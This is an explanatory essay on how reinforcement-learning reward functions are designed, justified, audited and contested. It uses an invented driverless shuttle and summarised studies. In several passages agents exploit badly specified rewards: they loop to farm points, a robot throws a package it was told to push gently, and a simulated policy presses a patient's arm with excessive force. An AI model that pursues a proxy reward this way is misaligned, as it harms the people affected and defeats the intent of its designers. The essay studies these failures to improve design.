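# Reward functions that can be justified: how to design, check, explain and contest them

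## What a reward function is and what it means to justify one

A reward function is a rule that gives a number to each step a decision-making system takes. The idea comes from reinforcement learning, a family of methods in which software tries actions, sees how they score, and learns to make a series of decisions, each of which changes the situation it faces next. Engineers have used these methods to play Go and poker, cool data centres and fine-tune language models, and researchers have tried them on self-driving cars. In each case, someone had to decide what counted as doing well, and the reward function expresses that judgement in numbers.

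When a system's decisions affect patients, passengers or pedestrians, those people can fairly ask why its reward function scores outcomes the way it does. Few people have the same concern about how a Go program keeps score.

### States, actions and returns

Murphy (2024) sets out the standard picture in *Reinforcement Learning*, a long overview of the field. An agent, the system that makes the decisions, interacts with an environment, which is everything outside it. At each step the agent is in some state (the facts about the situation that matter for what to do next) and takes an action. The environment then moves to a new state, and the reward function assigns the step a number. The agent's policy is the rule by which it picks an action in each state. A trajectory is the sequence of states and actions in one run, from start to end. In chess, the state is the position on the board, an action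 is a legal move and a trajectory is a whole game. The simplest reward function for chess gives 1 for the move that wins and 0 for every other move.

Adding up the rewards along a trajectory gives its return:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

Here r₀ is the reward for the first step, r₁ the reward for the second, and so on. The discount factor γ (gamma) is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. At γ = 0.99, a reward 100 steps away counts for about 37% as much as an immediate one. At γ = 1, the return is the undiscounted sum of the rewards. Control engineers put a minus sign in front of the return and call the result cost. In utility theory, the return is called utility.

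A policy produces different trajectories on different runs because traffic and weather vary. Training therefore aims to maximize the expected return, which is the average return over all the trajectories the policy could produce, weighted by their probability. This gives each policy a single score, so all possible policies can be ranked. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) point out in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* that a different scoring rule will typically rank policies differently, so even a flawless learning algorithm is limited by the scoring rule it optimizes.

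A small change to the rule can create a different task. Knox's lecture slides, *How to Specify Aligned Reinforcement Learning Problems*, use a grid of squares with one goal square. If the agent loses 1 for every move until it reaches the goal, the return is minus the number of moves, so maximising it means getting there fast, which is what the designer wanted. If the agent instead earns 1 for each move towards the goal and 0 for any other move, the return is the number of moves towards the goal, and the agent can increase it forever by stepping back and forth without arriving.

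All of this assumes that one number per step can represent what people want. The best-known form of this assumption is the reward hypothesis of Richard Sutton, one of the founders of the field, which says that everything people mean by goals and purposes amounts to maximising the expected sum of a reward signal. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) works out the conditions that goals must meet for the hypothesis to hold. Some of these conditions matter a good deal for public decisions. According to *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a reward function leaves no room for outcomes that are incomparable (neither better, nor worse, nor equal) or incommensurable (without a common measure). Someone who believes that no amount of saved time could offset an injury cannot express that belief by giving injuries a finite penalty.

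### A shuttle that can refuse a trip

In this invented example, a driverless shuttle has a 10 km trip to make, which takes 20 minutes. It earns 10 on arrival, loses 0.1 for each minute on the road, and loses 100 for a collision, which ends the trip. It can also refuse the trip, which scores 0. There is no discounting. The three outcomes (arrival, collision and refusal) follow the ones that Knox and colleagues use to test published reward functions for driving.

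| Trajectory | Arrival | Time | Collision | Return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completes the trip in 20 minutes | +10 | −2 | 0 | **8** |
| Refuses the trip | 0 | 0 | 0 | **0** |
| Collides halfway, after 10 minutes | 0 | −1 | −100 | **−101** |

The order looks sane. Arriving beats staying put, and staying put beats a crash.

This reward uses three outcome variables, which are measurable quantities that stand for things people care about: whether the shuttle arrived, how many minutes it spent on the road, and whether it hit anything. The reward is the sum of these variables, each multiplied by a weight. Shi and Knox (2026), in *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions*, favour this linear form partly because people can interpret it. The weights set how much of one outcome offsets another. One collision lowers the reward as much as 1,000 minutes on the road do, or as much as ten arrivals raise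 it. An arrival offsets 100 minutes, so a trip that takes longer than that scores worse than never leaving.

The best policy depends only on the ratios between rewards, so multiplying all the shuttle's numbers by ten doesn't change it. Adding a constant can change it when trips differ in length. If the shuttle gets an extra 0.2 per minute, each minute on the road now earns 0.1, so a slow trip scores higher than a quick one.

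Leaving out the discount is also a choice, and it is the usual one for trips that end. With γ = 0.99 per minute, a collision in the first minute would carry the full penalty of 100, while one in the twentieth would carry a penalty of about 83. It is hard to imagine a passenger agreeing that the later collision matters less. Knox and colleagues note that nearly all the driving papers they reviewed discount anyway, because it helps the learning algorithm. They treat discounting as part of the method for solving the task, not part of the task's definition.

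Shi and Knox call a reward function human-aligned when it adheres to a given preference ordering over trajectories. In his slides, Knox adds that it should also rank gambles as a person would. In his example, success scores 10, staying parked scores 0 and a crash scores −50, which is the right order. But a policy that succeeds nine times in ten and crashes the tenth time has an expected return of 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × (−50) = 4, which is higher than the return for staying parked, and few people would accept a ride with a one-in-ten chance of a crash. The shuttle's numbers also imply a tolerated collision rate, which a designer can work out before training starts.

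### Where the numbers come from

The shuttle has a hand-written formula. An engineer picked the quantities and the weights, and anyone with the document can redo the sums.

For many tasks nobody can write the formula. A helpful summary or a considerate lane change is easier to recognise than to define. So developers collect choices: people look at two behaviours, A and B, and pick the better one. A reward model is a reward function learned from data of this kind, usually by way of a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952:

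P(A preferred to B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B)))

The terms r(A) and r(B) are the scores the model gives the two behaviours. If the scores are equal, there is a 50% chance that a person picks A. If A scores 1 point higher, the chance is 73%, and if it scores 2 points higher, 88%. Training adjusts the model to make the choices people actually made as probable as possible. The formula uses only the difference between the scores, so the scores have no natural zero. The size of the difference reflects how consistently people chose, which is not necessarily how much they cared. If 73% of people pick A, it scores 1 point higher, whether the choice was a matter of taste or of somebody's safety.

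This is the usual first half of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which developers use to train chatbots. Knox cautions that the "reward function" in RLHF is not a reward function in the sense researchers normally use. In practice, nobody chose its weights, so anyone defending it must instead defend whose choices were used, what those people saw when they chose, and how far the fit holds for behaviour that nobody compared.

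Language-model developers also use automatic checkers and written rubrics. A checker runs tests on code, or compares the final answer to a maths problem with the known one, and returns 1 or 0. Murphy lists this as reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. A rubric is a list of criteria with points attached, such as 2 points if a medical answer tells the patient when to seek urgent help. A second language model typically does the marking. A rubric is much easier to argue about than the inside of a reward model because it is in plain words. But its points are still weights, and the marking model may not apply the criteria as their writers intended.

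### Explaining, justifying, auditing and contesting

People who want a reward function to be "accountable" may be asking for any of four things, and a designer can provide one without providing the others.

If a passenger asks why the shuttle didn't leave this morning, the operator can explain that the system estimated a high chance of collision on an icy road, and that a collision carries a penalty of 100. *Explainability and justification of automatic-decision making* (Tajouri, Meinard and colleagues, 2026) defines an explanation as a factual, historical account of the process that led to a decision, intended to help the listener understand it. A justification gives reasons for thinking the decision legitimate, and the person affected must be able to find those reasons reasonable. In the paper's example, a loan applicant who hears that her income is below the threshold may understand this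 perfectly and still question the threshold. To justify the refusal, the bank would have to point to a credit policy meant to keep borrowers out of risks they cannot bear, and to the statistics and regulations behind it. The shuttle's operator would likewise have to justify setting the penalty for a collision at 100 and not 1,000. More detail about the formula won't provide that justification, and good reasons for choosing a particular number are hard to find.

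The same paper's case study, French university admissions, shows how wide the gap can get. The ministry can describe its matching algorithm and cite the law that mandates it, but applicants still lodge around 23,000 appeals a year with the regional authorities. Tajouri and colleagues conclude that rejected candidates object more because they believed good students had earned the place they wanted than because they dispute the system's legality. A description of the algorithm does not address that complaint.

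*Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents* (2026) quotes a survey in which a justification shows why a decision is good and "may or may not" do so by explaining how it was made. This is risky because a justification can then leave out the real reasons. Tajouri and colleagues imagine a company whose software rejects job applicants from outside an affluent neighbourhood, and which says that it hires nearby to support the local economy. Many people would accept that reason, but it could be cover for discrimination. Earlier work by Henin and Le Métayer ties justification to a norm outside the system, such as a law or an ethical rule. Tajouri and colleagues think an outside norm is unnecessary and look instead at whether the recipient is persuaded in the course of an argument. Their own hiring example seems to count against relying on acceptance alone. For a reward function, it is safer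 to require both reasons for the outcomes and weights that the people affected could accept and a standard outside the reward against which a third party can check those reasons.

An audit checks whether the system does what its operator claims. *Can AI be Auditable?* (2025) defines an audit as a systematic, independent and evidence-based evaluation, typically against standards fixed in advance. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), which deals with the companies that build the most advanced AI systems, adds the verification of developers' own safety claims, with access to non-public information. An auditor of the shuttle would read the code to check that the penalty is 100, and the logs to check that every collision counted. Unless the standard sets a minimum penalty, an operator who claims 100 passes if the code has 100, and the auditor does not assess whether 100 is a reasonable number.

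Contestability is for people who think the number, or the decision, is wrong. Schmude et al. (2025) describe explainability as serving understanding, and contestability as allowing people to challenge and appeal. An explanation helps with an appeal, and *Conceptualising Contestability* (2021) treats it as an enabler. But the paper leaves open whether the explanation that helps someone decide to appeal is enough for the review that follows.

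In *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026) distinguish contesting a decision from recourse. Recourse takes the decision as correct and shows a person what to change, such as which debt to pay off before applying again. Someone who contests a decision presumes it may be mistaken and looks for evidence to overturn it. The paper also distinguishes the decision maker's norms from its beliefs. A bank's norm is to lend to people who will repay, with some accepted risk of error, and its belief is the estimate that this applicant will not repay. Freiesleben and colleagues concentrate on beliefs and hold decision makers to their own norms.

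The passenger at the icy stop could contest the refusal that way, by showing that the road was dry. A resident who thinks a collision should carry ten times the penalty is disputing the weights, which express the operator's norms, so evidence about the road will not help her. She needs to see the weights, the reasons for them, and the name of whoever has the power to change them. *Record Sufficiency* (2026) points out that nobody can contest a rule, an input or an authority that no one wrote down, and that even a complete record creates neither a right to contest nor a procedure for doing so.

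## Why reward functions are hard to justify

Sometimes an operator can't justify a collision penalty of 100 because nobody thought carefully about the number. But part of the difficulty comes from how reward functions work, so careful designers face it too.

### Only the total counts

The reward for a single step matters only through what it adds to the return. People who write reward functions tend to think about one step at a time, and rewards that seem sensible for each step can add up to an absurd return.

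*The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023) describes an experiment in which this happened. Thirty people worked with a simulated agent on a grid with food in one corner and water in another. The agent can eat only when it isn't thirsty. At each step it has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty, and then it has to go back to the water to drink. Its aim is to be fed for as many of 200 steps as possible. Participants had an hour to choose a learning algorithm, its settings and four rewards, one for each combination of hungry or fed and thirsty or not. All of them had used reinforcement learning in research or passed an in-depth course on it. Seventeen were PhD students and seven were advanced undergraduates.

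One simple reward function gives 1 for every step on which the agent is fed and 0 for every other step. Every available algorithm could learn from it, but 97% of participants added other rewards as hints. The researchers then worked out the best policy for each submitted reward function. Of the 30 functions, 16 (53%) failed to encode the task, meaning that in at least one arrangement of the food and water, an agent that maximised the reward perfectly would go hungry more than it had to. When the food and water were in adjacent corners, 25 of the 30 functions passed, but only 14 passed when they were in opposite corners.

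One participant reasoned that being fed and not thirsty is best (1.0), being hungry and thirsty is worst (−1.0), and having drunk is better than having eaten. The participant therefore assigned 0.3 to being hungry but not thirsty and −0.35 to being fed but thirsty. This ranking of situations is reasonable, but with these numbers the best policy is to drink forever and never eat. The agent can collect about 0.3 a step by standing at the water, while a trip to the food risks a walk back, hungry and thirsty, at −1 a step. That walk can take nine steps, which would cancel the reward from 30 steps of drinking.

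Most participants (83%) set their rewards by judging how good each situation was. Only 30% mentioned how rewards would accumulate. One of them warned that a positive reward for being hungry but not thirsty would keep the agent at the water. That participant's reward function still gave this state a reward of 0.5, and when the food and water were in opposite corners, the best policy was to stay hungry but not thirsty.

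Knox and colleagues describe a similar problem for self-driving cars. Suppose the reward for each step is the fraction of the route it covers, so a completed trip earns 1. On average, a car that always stops halfway scores the same as one that completes half its trips and cancels the rest before setting off. The researchers say they would much rather have the service that cancels for their own commutes.

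### Different rewards, same behaviour

Designers cannot justify a reward function's numbers just by pointing to the behaviour they produce, because very different numbers can produce the same behaviour. Participants in the food-and-water study wrote 107 different reward functions that were correct in the easier layouts. In the extreme case, where every step scores 0, every policy is optimal. Engineers use this freedom in potential-based shaping, which adds hints to the reward that provably leave the best policy unchanged.

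The shuttle example shows why this matters for justification. We can compare a collision penalty of 100 with one of 1,000, keeping the other numbers the same and assuming that any collision happens halfway through the trip. Refusing the trip scores 0.

| Chance of a collision | Expected return, penalty 100 | Expected return, penalty 1,000 | What the shuttle does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 7.99 | 7.90 | Sets off under both |
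| 1 in 50 | 5.82 | −12.18 | Sets off under 100, refuses under 1,000 |
| 1 in 5 | −13.80 | −193.80 | Refuses under both |

Both versions set off on a dry road and stay put in an ice storm. The resident's disagreement with the operator affects their behaviour only in road conditions between these extremes, so years of sensible service in good weather would be no evidence for one penalty over the other.

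*Settling the Reward Hypothesis* proves that if someone has sufficiently consistent preferences over every possible run, and over gambles between runs, the rewards that represent those preferences are unique except for their scale. A reward therefore gets its meaning from comparisons, including comparisons between risky options. To justify a penalty of 100, a designer has to produce the comparisons behind it, and a demonstration of good driving covers very few of them.

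### Exchange rates that nobody stated

The shuttle's weights make one collision as bad as 1,000 minutes on the road. Perhaps nobody at the company has ever said that or would agree with it, but a weighted sum always sets an exchange rate between outcomes because it converts them all into the same points. Leaving an outcome out doesn't avoid the problem, because that gives it a weight of zero.

Knox and colleagues tried to define "obeying the law" as an outcome for a self-driving car and found that even this outcome has no natural unit. The penalties for breaking traffic law include fines, hours lost to police and courts, and sometimes prison time, with no obvious way to convert between them. Knox and colleagues suspect that researchers set weights by trial and error partly because they have no principled way to compare such quantities. They also question the weighted sum itself, because it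 lets a gain in one outcome make up for a loss in another. This is wrong if a trip counts as a success only when the car arrives and hits nothing.

Passengers and pedestrians may also want different rates, so even a designer who uses a rate that somebody stated must explain why that person's view should count.

### The discount factor changes the goal

A discount factor chosen to help the algorithm learn can change the goal enormously. Suppose the shuttle makes one decision per second and the discount factor is 0.99. A loss of 100 that lies ten minutes ahead, which is 600 steps, then counts as

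100 × 0.99⁶⁰⁰ ≈ 0.24

The values listed in a reward function don't show how much each outcome affects a decision, because that also depends on the discount factor. With a discount factor of 0.99 per one-second step, rewards lose half their weight every 69 seconds. A penalty of 100 for a collision ten minutes away then counts for about 0.24 at the moment of decision, so an immediate gain of 0.25 outweighs it. A reader who sees only "collision: −100" in the documentation would not know this. To keep about 90% of a reward's weight over ten minutes, the discount factor would have to be about 0.9998.

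The length of a step matters just as much. If the shuttle makes ten decisions per second and keeps the discount factor at 0.99, rewards lose half their weight every seven seconds, and a collision ten minutes away has almost no weight. Yet only one of the ten driving papers that Knox and colleagues examined most closely fully described its reward function, discount factor, step length and conditions for ending a run.

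*Settling the Reward Hypothesis* treats the discount factor as part of what a person wants. Suppose one possible future is better than another, and the same step is added before both. If the difference between them matters to the person just as much as before, the discount factor for that step is 1. A factor of 0.99 means the difference matters 1% less. Some people may agree with that for some outcomes, but the fact that an agent trained faster with 0.99 is no reason for them to agree.

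Booth and colleagues trained agents on 5,196 reward functions for the food-and-water world and ranked the functions by how long the agents were fed. They then changed the discount factor from 0.99 to 0.8 and ranked the functions again. The correlation between the two rankings was 0.07, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation. With one reward function, agents were fed for roughly 94,000 training steps at 0.8 and roughly 13,000 at 0.99. These figures mix two effects, since the discount factor alters both the goal and how quickly an algorithm learns it. Either way, a reward function that works well with one discount factor may work badly with another, so designers need to justify the two together.

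### Tuning until the behaviour looks right

Most designers choose the numbers in a reward function by trial and error. They train an agent, watch what it does, adjust the reward and train again. Booth and colleagues surveyed 24 expert practitioners and found that 92% had designed their latest reward function this way. Knox and colleagues asked the teams behind published driving systems how they had chosen theirs. All eight teams that described their process had picked a weighted sum, then changed the weights or the outcomes by hand until the algorithm learned a policy that satisfied them.

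Tuning a reward function by trial and error produces working systems but gives poor reasons for the values chosen. Suppose a team raised the collision penalty from 50 to 100 because the car then drove better after a day of training. The new penalty reflects the learning algorithm and the amount of training, in addition to any view of how bad collisions are. With a different algorithm, 50 might have been enough.

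In the food-and-water study, Booth and colleagues looked for this kind of overfitting, in which a reward function suits one algorithm or group of settings and does badly elsewhere. They selected the 22 participants who had tried several reward functions and had submitted one that was correct at least in the easy layouts. They then retrained agents on every reward function these participants had tried, using standard versions of three algorithms. Fifteen of the participants (68%) had discarded a reward function that did much better than their final choice with at least one algorithm. One person's discarded version kept agents fed for about 138,000 steps of training with an algorithm called DDQN, compared with about 1,000 for the version that person submitted.

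The 68% figure comes from a fairly generous test, which counted anyone who had discarded a reward function that beat their final choice on any of three algorithms. The 53% who failed to encode the task are harder to dismiss. Even a perfect learner would learn the wrong behavior from their reward functions, which had only four numbers to set. Still, the evidence comes from one toy task, and the "experts" include people whose main qualification was a course.

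Knox and colleagues accept two kinds of trial and error. Designers may tune shaping rewards freely if they keep them separate from the true reward, because shaping rewards are part of the method for solving the task. They may also revise the true reward when watching an agent changes their understanding of what a good outcome is, but only to match that new understanding. For example, a shuttle team that notices passengers feeling sick and realises it forgot about comfort can explain to anyone why it changed the reward. Booth and colleagues similarly suggest defining the reward twice, once to specify the problem and once as a setting that helps the algorithm learn.

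### Handing the tuning to language models

Language models now do much of this work for simulated robots. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), from researchers at Anthropic and the University of Edinburgh, compares six published methods. In a typical method, a language model reads a description of the task and writes several reward functions as code. The system trains a policy on each, scores the policies, and returns the results to the model, which revises the best reward function. Most searches in the comparison ran for five rounds with eight candidates per round, so each trained 40 policies.

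Most of the resulting reward functions are weighted sums, and the later rounds mainly adjust the coefficients. An automated search therefore decides how much each term counts against the others, and the justification for each coefficient is that a policy trained with it scored well. Some methods also have the model describe the intent behind the reward code it writes. That description could be a useful record, but it is meant to improve the search, and it doesn't explain why a coefficient is 3 and not 5.

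The search also doesn't settle on one set of numbers. The researchers measured the distance between the models' reward functions and the ones that came with the benchmarks, on a scale where 0 means that both lead to the same best policies and unrelated functions score about 0.7. More rounds of revision generally brought the functions no closer, although the policies improved. Closeness also didn't predict how well the trained policies performed, with correlations of −0.08 on one group of tasks and 0.08 on another.

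A high score is weak evidence that a policy behaves well if the reward function leaves out something important. One policy for scratching a patient's itch scored well on the benchmark's reward but at one point pressed on the simulated arm with more than 3 kilonewtons of force, about the weight of 300 kilograms. Two of the paper's authors rated 257 video clips and found other high-scoring behaviour that looked nothing like what they had expected. This evidence is limited because there were only two raters, both insiders, and the tasks were all in robotics, but few people would defend the force the itch-scratching policy used.

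### What people without training can do

*Goals vs. Rewards* (Rani, Booth and Sreedharan, 2025) gives some reason to hope that involving the people a system affects is worthwhile, even though experts struggle so much with reward functions. It compares reward functions with goals, which are lists of facts that should be true at the end, such as "the suitcase is in the office".

In the main study, 15 people recruited online watched videos of a robot carrying a suitcase, an arm stacking blocks and a self-driving car collecting a passenger. For each video, they wrote a goal and a reward function that would produce the behaviour. They wrote the reward function by filling in a table of points for taking an action while some fact was true. Participants got 47% of the rewards right but only 18% of the goals, although the researchers had expected goals to be easier.

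The most common mistake with goals was to include something that was true only along the way, such as "the robot is holding the suitcase" when the robot puts it down at the end. Points for a passing event fit naturally into a reward function, unlike a fact that has to be true at the end. Two follow-ups tested this explanation. One used videos that marked when facts stopped being true, and the other gave points only for facts, not for actions.

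| Study | Correct goals | Correct rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Main study, 15 people | 18% | 47% |
| Videos showing when facts stop being true, 5 people | 73% | 67% |
| Points for facts only, 15 people | 67% | 67% |

The advantage of rewards disappeared once the format changed, but rewards never did much worse than goals. Another 15 people read a finished goal or reward function and picked the matching behaviour from three videos. They were right 93% of the time for goals and 91% for rewards. The result for rewards is encouraging for anyone who hopes to let the public inspect a reward function.

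Participants disliked writing rewards, though. It took them about 80% longer than writing goals, they rated the workload higher (12.7 against 9.4 on a scale of 0 to 20), and 87% found goals easier to specify. The tasks were also simple, with six or seven facts and four or five actions each. Nothing happened by chance, and the agent could not get stuck in a loop, which rules out the drink-forever mistake. A reward counted as correct if the behaviour in the video was among the best available under it. In the main study, 9% of the rewards met this standard but also allowed other behaviour. Writing a reward that fits one run is much easier than setting weights that work in every situation a shuttle might meet.

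### Whether one number per step can express every goal

The right reward function for a goal is sometimes hard to find because no function of the usual kind can capture that goal. The usual kind is Markov, which means that the reward for a step depends only on that step and not on earlier ones. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) defines a task in three ways: as a set of acceptable policies, as a ranking of policies, or as a ranking of trajectories, where a ranking may leave some pairs unranked. For each definition, the paper proves that some tasks have no Markov reward function.

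One of their examples has two decisions with two options each, and it can be applied to the shuttle's route. At each of two junctions, the shuttle can stay on the main road or cut through a residential street. Residents don't mind one shortcut per trip but object to two, so three policies are acceptable: no shortcut, the first only, or the second only. For these three to score the same, each shortcut must add 0 to the score. But then taking both also adds 0, so the policy that residents object to scores as high as the acceptable ones.

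A designer could put a small penalty on every shortcut. Two shortcuts would then score worst, as they should, but one would score worse than none, which the residents never asked for. The designer could instead add to the state whether the shuttle has already taken a shortcut, and penalise only the second. Abel and colleagues also provide algorithms that take a task and an environment and either produce a suitable reward function or report that none exists. Their proofs rest on counterexamples, while *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) goes further and derives exact conditions for tasks with several objectives, tasks that are sensitive to risk, and "modal" tasks, which concern what the agent could do as well as what it does.

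*Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (2022) points out that if the goal is a single fixed policy, a reward function always exists, because the reward can be 1 when the agent follows the policy and −1 when it doesn't. This reward is worthless as a justification because it only repeats the behaviour it is supposed to justify.

*Settling the Reward Hypothesis* makes a related objection to Abel and colleagues, that defining a goal as a ranking of behaviours leaves the agent little to work out. The paper starts instead from preferences over histories (records of what the agent observed and did) and over gambles between histories. It proves that a Markov reward function with a suitable discount can represent those preferences if and only if they meet five conditions. The table pairs each condition with someone who might reject it. The first person comes from the paper, and the others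 are illustrations.

| Condition | What it requires | Who might reject it |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | Of any two options, one is better or they are equally good | Someone who thinks justice and mercy can't be ranked |
| Transitivity | If A beats B and B beats C, then A beats C | A committee whose majority votes go round in a circle |
| Independence | Mixing two options with the same chance of a third doesn't change which is better | Someone who would toss a coin for the last hospital bed rather than simply give it to either of two equally ill patients |
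| Continuity | Some gamble between the best and the worst option is exactly as good as the middle one | Someone who would accept no risk of death, however small, for a quicker trip |
| Temporal γ-indifference | Putting the same step before two futures changes the gap between them only by the discount factor | The residents who accept one shortcut but not two |

With no discounting, the last condition would require the residents to be indifferent between one shortcut for certain and a coin toss between two shortcuts and none. They aren't, because one shortcut doesn't bother them but two do. If people's preferences meet only the first four conditions, a reward function still exists, but it has to depend on the whole history. The reward for each step is then the amount that step adds to the value of the history so far. Such a reward function may need more memory than a real system has, and a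 resident would find it very hard to read.

The two sets of results are compatible, but they have different implications for a designer. If Abel and colleagues' algorithm finds that no reward function fits, no choice of weights can be right, and the operator has to say which part of the demand it dropped or what it added to the state. The five conditions are claims about people, so an operator who chooses an ordinary reward function and says that it represents the residents' wishes is claiming that those wishes meet all five, usually without having asked the residents. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* urges designers to be aware of these restrictions when they turn a goal into a reward.

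Preferences over histories are probably the better starting point for justification, because people mostly object to what happens to them rather than to a whole policy. But regulators often think in terms of permitted behaviour, which is closer to a set of acceptable policies. A rule like "no more than one shortcut per trip" is easy to state and defend in that form, and difficulties arise only when someone has to express it as numerical rewards.

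## Choosing outcomes and weights that can be defended

A designer who kept a weight because training went well with it can give little justification to a resident who asks why it isn't ten times larger. Shi and Knox propose choosing the outcomes and weights before any training. The designer works out what the task is for and how to measure success, drops redundant measurements, and then sets the weights by asking someone to choose between invented trajectories. The result is a weighted sum like the shuttle's. Shi and Knox intend the procedure for people with no background in reinforcement learning, so it starts from a plain-language description of the task.

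### Asking why each objective matters

The designer lists everything the system ought to do and asks why each item matters. Often the answer is a more basic objective, and the designer asks why that matters too. The designer stops when the remaining objectives, which Shi and Knox call fundamental, cover the whole task. They credit the idea to Ralph Keeney, who advises people in his 1992 book *Value-Focused Thinking* to work out what they value before looking at their options.

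Each fundamental objective then needs at least one outcome variable. Shi and Knox give these examples for driving:

| Objectives people list at first | Fundamental objective | Outcome variable |
|---|---|---|
| Avoid traffic, avoid construction | Minimise time | Trip duration in seconds |
| Avoid tolls, take fuel-efficient routes | Minimise cost | Trip cost in dollars |
| Drive safely | Minimise collisions | Peak acceleration or jerk (how fast acceleration changes) |
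| Drive smoothly | Minimise passenger discomfort | Passenger satisfaction score |

Designers who ask why each term belongs in a driving reward function can remove many terms that are really advice about how to drive. A penalty for traffic, for example, would steer a car away from a busy road even when that road is the fastest. If the penalty is for travel time instead, the car avoids only the traffic that slows it down, and the designer can tell anyone who asks what the penalty is for.

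It's less clear when to stop asking why an outcome matters. Passengers care about time because they have other things to do, and a designer who keeps asking why will arrive at something like "a good life", which no sensor can measure. Shi and Knox leave the stopping point to the designer's judgement, so two careful designers could finish with different lists of outcomes.

They could also both forget an outcome. Knox and colleagues list outcomes that might matter in driving: progress, time, collisions, obeying the law, fuel, wear on the vehicle, the passengers' experience, and effects on everyone outside the vehicle, including pollution. The shuttle's reward covers the first three. Its designer may have good reasons for leaving out fuel, but a cyclist whom the shuttle passes too closely would want to know why the reward doesn't penalize close passes.

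An objective has no effect unless the reward measures it, even if everybody knows about it. In an example from *Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Subramanian and colleagues, 2026), the instruction was for a simulated humanoid robot to push a package gently to a target. A language model wrote and revised the reward code using a method called Eureka, and the trained robot threw the package to the target. The model had revised the code using only numerical scores, which didn't show how the package got there.

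Most outcome variables are stand-ins for objectives, and Shi and Knox suggest remedies for three common problems with them. If an objective has no measurable stand-in, the designer can split it into more concrete objectives. If a variable is unavailable during training, as passenger satisfaction would be in a simulator, the designer can use its causes instead. If a system could game one measure, the designer can add others so that it can do well on all of them only by doing roughly what people wanted.

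In their collision example, a crash produces a spike in acceleration, but so does the emergency braking that prevents a crash. A designer who used peak acceleration as the only measure of safety would teach the car not to brake hard.

### Dropping variables that others cover

This process usually produces more variables than designers want in a reward function. Each takes effort to measure, and some overlap. If the shuttle loses points for both minutes on the road and low passenger satisfaction, and passengers are dissatisfied mainly because trips are slow, then each extra minute lowers the reward by more than its listed weight.

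Shi and Knox handle this with a causal graph, a diagram with an arrow from one variable to another if the first affects the second. In this invented version for the shuttle, the costs are in arbitrary units:

| Candidate variable | Direct causes in the graph | Cost of measuring it |
|---|---|---|
| Trip time | None | 1 |
| Hard stops | None | 1 |
| Brake wear | Hard stops | 4 |
| Passenger satisfaction | Trip time, hard stops | 10 |

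A variable counts as covered if the designer selects it, or if it has direct causes in the graph and all of them are covered. Here, selecting trip time and hard stops covers all four variables at a cost of 2, whereas measuring all four would cost 16. Selecting hard stops alone would cover brake wear but not satisfaction, because slow trips also annoy passengers.

With four variables, anyone can find the cheapest selection by eye. For larger graphs, Shi and Knox turn the task into a minimum cut problem. Picture the arrows as pipes. Water enters at the variables that have no causes and flows towards the ones the designer wants to account for. Every variable has a valve, and closing it costs as much as measuring the variable. Shi and Knox prove that a selection covers everything if and only if closing its valves stops all the water. The cheapest selection is therefore the cheapest set of valves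 that stops the water, which is called a minimum cut. By a theorem that Lester Ford and Delbert Fulkerson published in 1956, the cost of that set equals the largest flow the network can carry when each valve's capacity equals its cost. Standard algorithms for finding the largest flow therefore also find the cheapest selection, and they are fast even on large graphs.

The graph helps justify a reward function because it records a reason for every omission. If a mechanic asks why the reward ignores brake wear, the designer can point to the arrow from hard stops to brake wear, and the mechanic can reply that hills wear out brakes too.

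The solution is only as good as the graph. Shi and Knox note that trip time and collisions affect each other, which would create a loop that the method doesn't allow. They keep the arrow from trip time to collisions and delete the one back, because trip time can be measured first. If that were the only arrow into collisions, selecting trip time would cover collisions too, and the method would leave them out of the reward function. To prevent this, the designer has to add the other causes of collisions, such as speed, weather and other drivers, or require that collisions be included. For any outcome that could injure someone, requiring it seems wiser than trusting that the list of causes is complete.

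When the designer can't put a single cost on each variable or isn't sure about some of the arrows, Shi and Knox offer a rougher method. The designer starts with a selection that seems sensible and, if it is over budget, replaces expensive variables with cheaper ones further up the graph. This can miss the best selection. It also moves the reward away from the outcomes people care about and towards their causes. For example, a designer who replaces collisions with speed and following distance is partly specifying how the car should drive.

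### Finding weights by asking for choices

People who set weights by hand don't agree on them. In a study reported in *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (2026), 11 participants tuned the reward function for Lunar Lander, a simulated spacecraft landing. Their weights varied widely, especially those for distance, tilt, crashes and safe landings. If the penalty for a crash depends that much on who sets it, a designer needs more than personal judgement to justify the choice.

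Shi and Knox get the weights from answers to "would you rather" questions about trajectories that the program makes up. Suppose the shuttle's reward has just two terms, a penalty for each minute on the road and a penalty for each hard stop. Only the ratio between them matters, so the thing to find is how many minutes a hard stop is worth. A passenger might answer three questions like this:

| Trip A | Trip B | Choice | What it implies about a hard stop |
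|---|---|---|---|
| 20 minutes, 1 hard stop | 21 minutes, no hard stops | B | Worse than 1 extra minute |
| 20 minutes, 5 hard stops | 32 minutes, no hard stops | A | Not as bad as 2.4 extra minutes |
| 20 minutes, 2 hard stops | 23 minutes, no hard stops | B | Worse than 1.5 extra minutes |

On a graph with the penalty for a minute on the horizontal axis and the penalty for a hard stop on the vertical axis, each pair of penalties is a point in a quarter of the plane. Each question corresponds to a straight line through the point where both penalties are zero. Pairs on one side of the line favour trip A and pairs on the other favour trip B, so the answer eliminates one side. Before the first question, the possible pairs fill an angle of 90 degrees. The three answers narrow it to about 45, 22 and 11 degrees, because each line roughly halves the angle that is left. With three weights, the lines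 become planes and the remaining region is a cone with flat sides. Answers narrow the region in the same way when there are more weights.

An operator who now sets the penalty for a hard stop at 2 minutes can use the passenger's answers to defend that figure against someone who proposes 1 or 3. But the answers fit 1.6 as well as 2, so if that difference would change what the shuttle does, the operator has to ask more questions.

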